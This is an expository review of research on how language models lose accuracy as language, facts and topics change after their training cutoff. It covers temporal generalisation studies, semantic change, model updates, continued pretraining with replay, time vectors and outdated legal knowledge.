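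Luu and colleagues found that the yearly loss in performance varied widely between tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, models lost 7.72 points a year when identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, and 5.46 when identifying the publisher of a news article. They lost 1.38 points a year in summarising news, and only 0.26 in predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The source of the text does not determine the loss, since models lost only 0.96 points a year on another task with tweets, deciding whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organisation.

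The model fine-tuned on politicians' tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve. But Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. A model that had learned to predict "Republican" in unclear cases would therefore do worse in 2020 even if no word had changed its meaning. The presidency had also passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so criticism of the president probably indicated the opposite party. The highest score in the study is therefore a poor measure of how fast language changes.

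### Whether pretrained models decline

In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a pretrained model's performance does not necessarily get worse over time. They chose four tasks in which the correct answer does not depend on the date. The table shows their results for RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, after fine-tuning on the oldest or the newest available examples.

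| Task | Oldest examples, first test period | Oldest examples, last test period | Newest examples, last test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets (2014–2019) | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news (1987–2004) | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Judging product reviews (2001–2018) | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Identifying a newspaper section (1987–2004) | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The first two columns of scores show how a fixed model performed over time. It improved on two tasks and got worse on the other two. The last two columns compare models on the same text, and the model trained on newer examples did better on all four tasks. Luu and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, so their findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and Nenkova.

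A fixed model's score can rise even as it falls behind models with newer examples, because some years' texts are easier than others. RoBERTa scored between 67 and 70 on tweets from 2018 and between 77 and 80 on tweets from 2019, whatever year its examples came from. The large improvement in the first row of the table is therefore little evidence about ageing. The model with examples from 2014 was still 2.2 points behind the one with examples from 2018.

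A bank can check whether its agent makes more mistakes than it did last year by tracking the fixed model's scores over time. To find out whether a newer model would make fewer mistakes, it can test both models on the same recent cases.

The labelled examples in this study were old, but RoBERTa itself was less out of date, because its pretraining text included news up to February 2019 and so overlapped with the test periods. This pretraining helped. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model on the labelled examples alone, its score for newspaper sections fell more steeply than RoBERTa's, from 59.7 to 48.0 over the years.

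They argue that the overlap in time was not the reason, because two models whose pretraining text ended earlier also improved on product reviews from 2016–2018. But this check again uses a fixed model's scores, so the later reviews may have been easier.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, separated the age of the pretraining text from the age of the task examples. They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. For five of the tasks used by Luu and colleagues, they fine-tuned each model on examples from every available year and tested it on every year.

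On average, performance fell by 2.84 points for each year between the examples and the test, and by 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. The loss from the pretraining gap remained even when the examples came from the same year as the test. This loss was steeper when the test was later than the pretraining text than when it was earlier, though the model from 2022 did worse than older models on material from the Obama years.

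*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared existing models on social media tasks and found no clear relationship between performance and whether the pretraining text covered the test period. In recognising names, for instance, examples from the test period raised scores by an average of 3.5% for models whose pretraining covered that period and 3.8% for the rest. The models also differed in ways other than their dates, and those differences could hide a loss as small as the 0.41 points a year that Longpre and colleagues found.

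People who use a current model as an agent usually give it instructions instead of fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples, so the age of the pretraining text matters more than the age of the fine-tuning data. However, the figure of 0.41 comes from a much smaller model than those in use today and may not apply to them.

### Models trained on a single year

Lazaridou and colleagues trained their models on many years of text at once, which makes it hard to see how the loss grows from one year to the next. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) instead trained a separate model on each year of web text in three collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. Every model had 411 million parameters and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

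Their measure is the loss L, the logarithm of perplexity. Because some years' texts are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. If a model trained on text from 2015 had a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020, and a model trained on text from 2020 had a loss of 3.04, the excess loss would be 0.06. The older model's perplexity would be about 6% higher, since e^0.06 ≈ 1.06.

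In all three collections, excess loss was smallest when the training and test text came from neighbouring years, and it grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It grew faster for test text written after the training text than for test text written before it. One likely reason is that later web text still discusses earlier events and includes many old pages, while earlier text contains nothing about what happened afterwards.

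These results come from a cleaner design and much newer text than the 2021 results, but they do not isolate changes in language. Pages are dated by the year a program collected them, and the program's coverage changed. In 2017 the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. Thomas and colleagues also found signs of a sharp rise in AI-generated text after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A model trained on text from 2016 might therefore do worse on text from 2024 partly because the newer text comes from different websites and more of it is AI-generated.

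### Old test items and the training cutoff

Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on two sets of dated questions. In one, the model had to work out which papers a scientific text cited. Its scores fell from the oldest papers, published in 2012, to the newest, from 2025. In the other, the model answered questions about news articles published between 2007 and 2020, and its scores were higher for newer articles.

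Neither trend is good evidence that performance declines after a training cutoff, because all the news articles and at least most of the scientific papers are older than the model's cutoff. The trends could also reflect changes in the test items over the years. In the citation test, for example, the model chose from all the papers that the text's source cited, so the task would become harder if later papers had longer reference lists. Thomas and colleagues do not test this explanation.

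In one test, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 classified Reddit posts, each with an image and a title, as true or fake. The posts dated from 2012 to 2019, and half of each year's sample was fake. Both models did substantially better on newer posts, although every post was years older than their training cutoff of August 2024. A change in performance across years can therefore show that the date of the text matters without showing that the model is out of date.

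When a test's answer key is out of date, a newer model can lose points for giving correct, current answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' answers with older test sets and with current facts. In 70% of the comparisons, the models' answers agreed more with the current facts than with the official answers.

When a model does get worse on newer text, the decline need not start at its stated cutoff. Researchers can estimate how recent a model's knowledge is by using perplexity to find the period whose text it predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares such estimates with the stated cutoffs of several models. RedPajama-7B's training data ran to June 2023, but its estimate was June 2019. Pythia-1B's estimate was only six months before its cutoff. Two agents whose models have the same stated cutoff may therefore differ in how recent their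 knowledge is.

### Before and after release

In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built FreshBench, which tests a model on text and questions from before and after its release. They used the release date instead of the training cutoff so that the model could not have seen the later material.

The measure of how well models predicted a text was its total negative log probability divided by its number of characters. Lower values are better, as with perplexity, but this measure allows comparison between models that divide words into different tokens. Performance got worse over time on BBC news but hardly changed on new Wikipedia articles.

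The subjects of the texts explain much of this difference. About 98% of a sample of the Wikipedia texts dealt with historical material, while about 92% of the BBC texts dealt with recent events. A recently written article on the history of India, for example, may contain almost no new information.

Scientific abstracts even became easier for language models to predict, with a sharp improvement around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people had begun to write more like language models. If so, this change can make newer text easier for an old model to predict.

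The other half of FreshBench consists of forecasting questions, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on a given day. Models were usually much less accurate on questions from after their release. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 correctly answered 66% of the questions from before its release, but between 36% and 47% of those from the two-month periods after it.

This drop is hard to interpret as ageing, because the task changes at the same time. The training data may include the outcomes of earlier questions, but the model has to predict the outcomes of later ones. Even a model whose handling of language stayed perfectly current would do worse on the later questions.

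If a model kept getting worse with age, its scores should keep falling after release. GPT-4 scored 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43% in the five periods, with no steady decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 48% in its first period to 23% in its second, July and August 2024. But many other models also had their lowest scores in those two months, which suggests that the questions were harder.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that scores on questions from different dates are not enough to distinguish leaked answers from better knowledge of recent times or forecasting skill. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a matched set of questions whose answers cannot have leaked. Five of the models they tested did better on questions from before the cutoff than on those from after it, but showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested.

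Puzzles avoid some of these difficulties because solving them usually requires little knowledge of current events. According to *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine recent models all scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after their cutoffs than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Only 56 puzzles were from after the cutoff, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

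### Larger and stronger models

A larger model predicts text better but does not necessarily age more slowly. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 448 million parameters, about 60% more than their other models, on the older text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than that of the smaller model trained on the same text, but both rose at about the same rate over time. By the end of 2019, the smaller control model, which was trained on newer text, had become better than the larger model at predicting both news collections.

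Longpre and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 0.41 points for each year between its pretraining text and the test data, while one with 20 million parameters lost only 0.08. They suggest that very small models may not be able to use subtle differences between periods.

In most of Agarwal and Nenkova's tasks, by contrast, larger versions of a model fine-tuned on old examples declined less over time, or improved more, than smaller ones. In finding names in tweets, for instance, the smallest version of BERT lost an average of 0.4 points compared with its first test period, while the largest gained 2.7.

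These results may differ because the studies varied the age of different kinds of data. Agarwal and Nenkova think that small models retain less from pretraining and so rely more on the labelled examples. If so, old examples should hurt small models more than large ones, and old pretraining text should do the opposite. Only the second prediction held in the results of Longpre and colleagues. Old pretraining text and old examples both hurt their larger model more, with old examples lowering its score by 2.84 points a year, compared with 2.36 for the smaller model.

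Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster after release. In their forecasting test, this depends partly on whether the decline is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. By July and August 2024, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had fallen 23 percentage points, from 66% to 43%, while Phi-2, a much weaker model, had fallen 16, from 31% to 15%. But Phi-2 started with fewer correct answers to lose, and it lost about half of its original score, compared with about a third for GPT-4.

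The stronger models' scores don't fall faster in *Puzzling-Bench* either. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the higher scores on the old puzzles and the smallest drop, from 66.7% to 60.7%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 56.5% to 32.0%. There are too few new puzzles to show that stronger models age more slowly, but the result is another reason not to assume that they age faster.

### Preparing a model for text that does not exist yet

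If language and events changed in a regular way, developers might be able to adjust a model in advance. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested whether this works without data from the future. They used models with 70 million to 770 million parameters and tasks that included predicting news text, summarising news and sorting scientific papers. At each step, they took saved copies of a model's parameters from successive months or years and tried to calculate a better set for the next period.

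Suppose one parameter was 0.50 last year and is 0.54 now. The simplest choice is to keep the latest value, 0.54. Averaging the two copies gives 0.52. Scaling the latest copy down by 5% gives about 0.51, which might make the model less dependent on the peculiarities of its latest training text. Extrapolation assumes that the recent change will continue:

next value = 0.54 + α × (0.54 − 0.50)

With α = 1, the prediction is 0.58. The researchers applied each method to all of a model's parameters together and compared the result with using the latest copy.

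No method was consistently better than the latest copy. Every method except scaling down made performance worse on some of the datasets. In extrapolation, the best α was sometimes negative, meaning that a step back towards the older parameters worked better than a step forward.

This is difficult partly because models with different parameters can behave identically, so the change in parameters from one copy to the next may have little to do with how language is changing. Larger models or other methods might do better, but no calculation from old parameters can supply a fact that was absent from the old text. The word *COVID-19*, for example, did not appear in the news before late 2019. A model needs newer text to learn such a word, either in its instructions or through further training.

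## How much of the decline comes from changed word meanings

No published study appears to have measured how much of the decline comes from words changing meaning. The available figures suggest that the share is small in news text over a year or two, and that new names, facts and topics matter more. However, an individual word that has changed meaning can cause more errors than a completely unfamiliar one.

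### Five causes of decline

A model can do worse on newer text for at least five reasons:

- New words appear, such as *Novichok*, the poison in the 2018 attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal, which few newspapers had mentioned before.
- Names and facts change. Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, so a model with an earlier cutoff has the wrong name for that office.
- Topics shift. During an epidemic, newspapers print more sentences about hospitals, in words that everyone already knew.
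- The mix of labels changes, as it did in the politicians' tweets that Luu and colleagues used.
- Old words gain new senses. Montanelli and Periti (2023), in *A Survey on Contextualised Semantic Shift Detection*, give the example of *rock*. Its musical sense came to include a lifestyle, while its other sense, stone, stayed the same.

Only new senses of old words count as semantic change. A single event can cause errors in several ways. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, brought a new word, new facts and new topics, so an error can't always be traced to a single cause.

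For perplexity, the division is simple arithmetic once every word in the test text belongs to one class. The older model's extra loss (its gap to a newer model in log perplexity) adds up over the classes:

total extra loss = Σ (class's share of the text) × (extra loss per word in that class)

A class can therefore contribute a lot either because the older model predicts its words very badly or because its words are very common.

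### Which words the older model predicts badly

Lazaridou and colleagues broke down the gap between their older model and their control model by part of speech. The gap widened fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The older model did badly on the names of people whose position had changed, such as *Bolsonaro* and *Pompeo*. But common nouns, the most frequent part of speech, drove the overall trend. The gap also widened faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle.

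The results for proper nouns and numbers suggest that the decline there comes from new names and facts. The results for common nouns are harder to interpret, because a noun can become less predictable when its topic is new. For example, a model might assign a low probability to *poison* in an article about a former spy, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed.

Lazaridou and colleagues also examined 287 newly prominent words, which occurred at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the older model's training text or at least five times less common there. These words had a perplexity of about 110, compared with 22 for all words. This difference doesn't measure ageing, because it compares different words rather than different models, and rare words are hard for any model to predict.

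A rough calculation still indicates how much of the extra loss comes from the new words. They occur 87,636 times in the 24,000 test articles, making up 0.66% of the roughly 13 million words. The total extra loss is the natural logarithm of 22.45/21.11, or 0.062. If the control model predicted the new words as well as it predicted the average word, the extra loss on each would be about 1.65. The new words would then contribute 0.0066 × 1.65 = 0.011, or 18% of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since even a current model would predict most of these words less well than the average word.

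By the same arithmetic, changed senses probably do not explain most of the decline. To explain all of it, at the same extra loss of 1.65, writers would have to use about one word in 27 in a sense the older model had not learned, which is hard to believe after two years. A new sense can also make neighbouring words harder to predict, but even if this tripled the effect, writers would still have to use about one word in 80 in a new sense.

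A changed word sense can cause harm even if it accounts for only a small share of the perplexity. A model could predict the phrase "flagged as high-risk" well and still apply "high-risk" to the wrong payments.

### A new word's second appearance

The most useful result from these experiments is about words that appear more than once in an article. The table shows the older model's perplexity on the newly prominent words, first with its parameters fixed and then with updates on the incoming articles.

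| Occurrence in the article | Fixed model | Updated on incoming text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 695 | 357 |
| Second, with the first still in view | 76 | 44 |
| Second, with the first out of view | 2,719 | 1,430 |
| All occurrences | 110 | 66 |

The fixed model's perplexity was nine times lower on a word's second occurrence, when the first was in the context, than on the first. Its parameters were the same for both, so the improvement came from the context. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this to copying, in which a language model gives words that appeared earlier in the text a higher probability of appearing again.

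The perplexity of 2,719 overstates the harm of having a word's first occurrence out of the model's range. If that were the only difference, the model should predict the second occurrence about as well as a first one, with a perplexity near 695. The excess probably comes from the kind of article involved. The model could use about 1,600 previous tokens, and the average article had 551 words, so only unusually long articles could have two occurrences that far apart. A word that appears twice at such a distance may also have little to do with the article's main subject.

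A model's ability to copy a word that was absent from its training data does not show that it can apply the word correctly. After an article has mentioned Novichok once, a model can predict the word after "poisoned with" without any information about what Novichok is.

A better test of understanding gives a word a new meaning and asks a question whose answer depends on it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave three recent models 1,244 such questions, all written by people. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the new meanings, the two GPT models answered according to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definitions must have changed their answers, which copying a word would not be enough to do.

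### Updating on the incoming text

The updates in the table come from dynamic evaluation. As new articles arrive, a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts them better. This lowered perplexity by 40% on the newly prominent words, but by only about 1% over all words, from 22.45 to 22.17. The control model still had a lower perplexity, at 21.11. By the same arithmetic as before, the newly prominent words account for roughly a quarter of the improvement, although they make up less than 1% of the text.

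Lazaridou and colleagues also tried updating only part of the model. In one version, they updated only the embedding layer, which holds a vector for each token. In another, they updated only the biases, a much smaller set of constants spread over all the layers.

| Parameters updated | News, smaller collection | News, larger collection | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
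| Embeddings only | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
| Biases only | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| All | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |

New word vectors helped least in all three collections, though one might expect them to help most if changed meanings of individual words were the main problem. This is only weak evidence against semantic change as a cause, because a model's later layers also affect how it interprets a word in context.

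Repairing the effects of age explains only part of the improvement from updating. On scientific abstracts, the updated model did better than the control model, which had a perplexity of 21.38 and had already learned from text from the same period. The control model might have improved with updates too. Updating also made the older model worse at predicting old text.

### Tests that link semantic change to decline

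In *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that words with shifted meanings contribute much more to the decline than other words. They grouped each word's occurrences by similar use and measured how much the groups' shares changed between periods. They then hid words in scientific abstracts from 2017 to 2021 and had BERT predict them. Perplexity was much higher for the most shifted words than for random, frequent or important ones. But a word with varied uses is hard to predict in any year, so this result alone doesn't show that changes in meaning caused the decline.

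In a second, more direct test, they continued BERT's pretraining on abstracts from 2021, preferentially hiding the shifted words so that the model had to learn to predict them. They then fine-tuned it on older labelled examples and tested it on other abstracts from 2021. It scored 86.3 on average, compared with 84.4 after the same training with randomly hidden words. On three other datasets, the method gained 0.8 to 1.7 points.

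The gains are real, but other results in the paper make it doubtful that they come from learning new senses:

- The selected words included names and numbers whose meanings had not changed. In a sample of 1,000 candidate words, about 90% had hardly shifted at all.
- The method helped about equally on test abstracts with and without any of the 100 most shifted words. The average gain was 1.6 points in both groups.
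- About half of the gain remained when the pretraining text came from the same year as the labelled examples instead of 2021. The model could not have learned later senses from that text.

Hiding informative words may simply be a good way to train a model. A fairer comparison would target equally informative words with stable meanings.

Ishihara, Takahashi and Shirai (2022), in *Semantic Shift Stability*, tested whether semantic change can warn of a decline in language model performance. They trained 12 language models on Japanese financial news, with data starting in 2010 and ending in successive years. They also trained small word2vec models on each year's news and averaged how stable the word vectors were from one year to the next. Stability was lowest in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and the language models got worse unusually fast in 2016 and 2020. In 2016, the perplexity of the model trained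 on news from 2010 and 2011 rose by 10.5% of its original level, compared with 1.7% the year before.

Such a warning would take little computation, since training word2vec on a year of news took about 20 minutes on a laptop, while the largest language model took 39 hours on a machine with eight specialised processors. But the words whose vectors moved most were poor examples of semantic change. They included *donald* and *trump* in a parallel set of English news from 2016, and the Japanese for *new coronavirus* in 2020. An election or a pandemic moves word vectors and also makes the news harder to predict, so the two measures can rise and fall together even if no word changes its meaning. The stability scores are also hard to interpret, because the formula that Ishihara and colleagues took from Guo and colleagues should give every word a score of 1.

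*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring the share of the decline that comes from changed word meanings. It scores how far each test text differs from a model's training text in word choice, grammatical structure and word meaning. The meaning score is the average distance between the contextual embeddings of the same word in the two texts.

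Chang and colleagues ran one test on Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015, with a separate model for each year. They used the three scores to predict each model's accuracy on reviews from later years, then compared the errors with those of a simple forecast that accuracy would not change. Used alone, the meaning score gave errors 10% larger than the simple forecast, and the word choice score gave errors 6% larger. All three scores together gave errors 15% smaller.

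This gives little support for semantic change as a cause, but there was also little decline to explain, since accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from the training year to later years. Chang and colleagues had given each year the same mix of products and equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which removed two possible causes of decline. The three scores also overlap, so the results cannot show what share of the errors each accounts for.

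Several benchmarks test changed senses more directly, but they measure how well a model can tell senses apart, not how much worse it becomes as usage changes after its cutoff. In TempoWiC, a model has to decide whether a word means the same in two tweets from different times. HistoWiC sets the same task with sentences from different historical periods. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) covers words that have both slang and standard senses and can gain one sense while losing another. The systems tested in that paper all scored about 0.5 out of 1 when every sense counted equally, because they did badly on rare slang senses.

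To measure how much of the decline comes from changed senses, researchers would have to mark the words in recent text that have a sense newer than an older model's training data. They could then compare that model with a newer one on those words and on equally common words whose senses had not changed.

### Edited passages with the same answers

Models can also do worse on changed text when the passage they are given contains the answer. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced the passages in Wikipedia-based reading tests with versions that Wikipedia's editors had written at other times. The study tested eight models whose training data is public on these passages, and grouped the passages by their similarity to the versions in that data.

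Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On a set of yes/no questions, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 71.1% of questions correctly for the most similar passages and 12.5% for the least similar. People who read samples of the same passages showed no consistent decline, so damaged or unanswerable passages are probably not the main explanation.

The figure of 12.5% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, and the choice of questions may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues left out every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. The remaining yes/no questions are mostly ones on which the model's first guess is wrong. The model will tend to repeat that guess if an unfamiliar passage has little influence on it.

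The study measures the similarity of whole passages, not changes in word senses. An editor can reorganise a paragraph or add a new topic without using any word in a new way. The results therefore suggest that a model can struggle with unfamiliar text even when every word keeps its meaning. All eight models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, so stronger models may be less affected.

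### Words with a local definition

A contract can give a common word a special meaning. A model that has not seen the definition is much like one whose cutoff came before a word changed meaning, because both have learned only the usual sense. Wu and Xiao tested this situation with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The table shows how often two models answered incorrectly without the definitions.

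| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words with new meanings caused more errors than new words, probably because a model has to work out an invented word's meaning from context but already has a plausible reading of a familiar one. Real semantic change is usually less severe, because it happens gradually and most uses of a word keep their old sense.

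The errors were also hard to detect. Wu and Xiao took the 229 invented-vocabulary questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash first got wrong and asked each one ten more times. On 93 of them, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. For common words with new meanings, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An agent that requests help only when its confidence is low would miss many of these errors.

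Supplying the definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on these questions from 69.9% to 96.6%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term, without seeing the source, accuracy reached only 70.8%. Its explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct answers wrong.

Definitions helped less in real contracts. Across 1,500 contract questions, they corrected only 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors and made 83 correct answers wrong. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" meant only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause required the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor had to report a similar name that was not on the list, the model answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

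Some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. A model had drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. Other errors may come from definitions that refer to other parts of the contract. In one question, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Wu and Xiao could not tell how much each cause contributed.

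A relevant definition also has to be in the model's input. Many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages from it. In Wu and Xiao's tests of such searches, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

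## What a model update does to the meaning of a term

Two agents may agree on the meaning of "high-risk" in March but apply the term differently in June because a developer has updated one of them. The effect depends on what the developer changed.

### Five kinds of update

| Kind of update | What changes | What could happen to "high-risk" |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | All parameters, learned from scratch on a newer collection of text | The model learns a different mixture of uses |
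| Continued pretraining | Existing parameters, adjusted on newer text | New uses gain weight and older ones may fade |
| Fine-tuning | Existing parameters, adjusted on examples of good answers | The examples move the line between risky and safe payments |
| New system prompt | The standing instructions | A definition or a call for caution widens or narrows the term |
| Retrieval of current documents | The text the model receives with each case | A new guideline overrides the usage learned in training |

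Any of these can change how a model applies a word. The last two don't change the parameters, so even a fixed model can start to apply a term differently. They are also easier to inspect and undo, because a person can read the old instructions or documents and restore them.

Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a term even if all the training examples are years old. If developers reward a model for caution, it may call more payments "high-risk" even though nobody outside the company has changed how they use the term. Commercial releases often combine several kinds of update, so it is hard for a customer to tell which one changed a judgement.

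### Learning new text without losing the old

Continued pretraining takes much less compute than starting again, but a model can lose older material while it learns the new. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured this on 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on pages from May 2013, then updated it month by month until July 2024. The table compares its perplexity with that of a model trained on all the months together.

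| Training method | Earlier months | Latest month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Half new text, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

The model trained only on new text predicted the latest month best but forgot much of the earlier text. Mixing old text back in, known as replay, prevented most of the forgetting but made the model slightly worse on the latest month. The updated model trained on 2.6 times less text than the seven models trained from scratch.

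Another method penalised the model for giving different outputs from the previous month's version. This left the loss on earlier months at 8.5%, even though it seems like a direct way to keep a term stable. A stronger penalty might have done more.

Replaying older text during an update improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which appeared in 2016. Much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed, so it contained nothing about it. Replay could similarly help a model retain an established use of a term but slow its learning of a recent one.

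In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) replayed old examples on a schedule borrowed from flashcard programs. An example that the model predicts fairly well returns after 1, 6, 15 and then 38 training steps. If its perplexity is too high, the interval resets to 1. They tested this on Llama 3.2, an assistant model with 3 billion parameters, updating it with sentences that Wikipedia editors added or changed between November 2023 and January 2024.

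Plain continued pretraining nearly tripled the model's average perplexity on facts from before its cutoff, from 2,112 to 6,209. With scheduled replay, the average rose only to 2,785. However, a perplexity of 2,112 means the original model already predicted these facts badly, and a few very bad predictions can dominate such an average.

The model's accuracy on questions about older Wikipedia articles, which is easier to interpret, fell from 50.2% to 43.0% after plain training and was 51.6% with the schedule. Plain training also halved the model's score on school mathematics, from 77.6% to 38.8%, although the new text had nothing to do with mathematics. Replaying randomly chosen old examples reduced the mathematics score further, to 6.8%, while the schedule kept it at 76.7%.

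The failure of random replay is surprising given the results of Li and colleagues. One possible reason is that Atreya and colleagues started from a model already trained as an assistant, and training it on plain text may have damaged how it answers questions. They also trained only one model per method, so the result could be peculiar to that run.

Both studies show that an update can damage abilities its developer did not intend to change. The use of an agreed term could be one of those abilities, but neither study tested whether a model applied a word to the same cases before and after an update.

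### A period as a direction in parameter space

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, describe the effect of a period's text as a change in a model's parameters. They fine-tuned copies of T5, an older language model, on text from single years or months, and subtracted the original parameters from the new ones:

τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pre)

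The model's original parameters are θ(pre), and its parameters after training on text from period t are θ(t). The difference, τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pre), is called a time vector.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, 0.50 and 0.20. Training on text from 2012 changes them to 0.54 and 0.20, and training on text from 2016 changes them to 0.50 and 0.26. The time vectors are the changes, (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.06). Adding half of each to the original parameters gives 0.52 and 0.23, which may suit text from the years in between.

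Time vectors from neighbouring years were more alike than those from distant years, and mixing two of them gave some improvement on the years between. When identifying a politician's party from a tweet, the 2015 and 2020 models averaged 0.69 and 0.70 on those years. An equal mixture of the two scored 0.78, and models trained on the test year scored 0.83. Part of this gain may come from the changing balance of Republican and Democratic tweets described earlier, since a mixture could cancel two opposite biases. In predicting news, the better of the two models had a perplexity of 13.84, and the mixture lowered it only to 13.77.

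A time vector captures much more than the meanings of words. Models trained on one month of news did relatively well on the same month in other years. Word meanings do not follow a yearly cycle, so the vectors must also reflect seasonal topics. A developer who added the vector for 2012 to restore the old use of one term would also bring back the topics of 2012.

Nylund and colleagues also used only unlabelled text from a later year to update a model trained on old labelled examples. They added to the model the difference between the later and earlier time vectors for unlabelled text. This often improved the scores, but they tried 324 combinations of scaling factors for each test and reported the best. Enlarging the model's own old vector, without any newer text, sometimes helped too. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the later period's usage.

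### Why a stated cutoff says little about usage

A model learns usage from all of its training text, not only from the part written just before its cutoff. Suppose a term switched completely to a new meaning at the start of 2024, and a model's training text was split equally among the years 2014 to 2025. Only the last two of the twelve years, or about 17% of the text, would show the new meaning. The model could still use the term mostly with its old meaning despite its recent cutoff.

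Recently collected web pages also contain a lot of old text. Li and colleagues found that a model often predicted facts from a given month's Wikipedia best only after training on web pages collected years later.

The same problem affects questions about the present. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, point out that a model's answer to "who is the current president?" can depend on which presidents its training text mentions most. They also looked for features, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Some features responded to years in general and others to particular years or events, such as the coronavirus pandemic.

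Reversing the activity of 31 features for years in general moved the model away from the answer for the year named in the question. A date in the prompt therefore influences which period's answer the model gives. Stating an agreement's date might help an agent apply the terms as people used them at the time, but the experiment tested the model on facts, not on the meanings of words.

Researchers can also estimate a model's real cutoff from the words it predicts poorly. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918, then tested them on older and newer words in matched sentences. The largest model scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer words, where a higher score means worse prediction. Modern Polish models showed no such gap. This method works for words that did not exist before the cutoff, but it would miss an old word with a new sense.

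### Old and new versions of a law

Statutes show the influence of old and new text on a model clearly because each version has a known starting date. In the study of German law by Prior and colleagues, 115 of the 312 questions concerned amendments made after the models' cutoffs. Without sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of these cases, but many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would often succeed. The model relied entirely on the right version of the law in only 14% of cases, and its reasoning was never fully correct. It never declined to answer for lack of information. When the researchers supplied the law in force on the date of the case, it reached the right outcome in 83% of cases.

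The other 197 questions required an older version of a law. In one, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 made such orders lawful.

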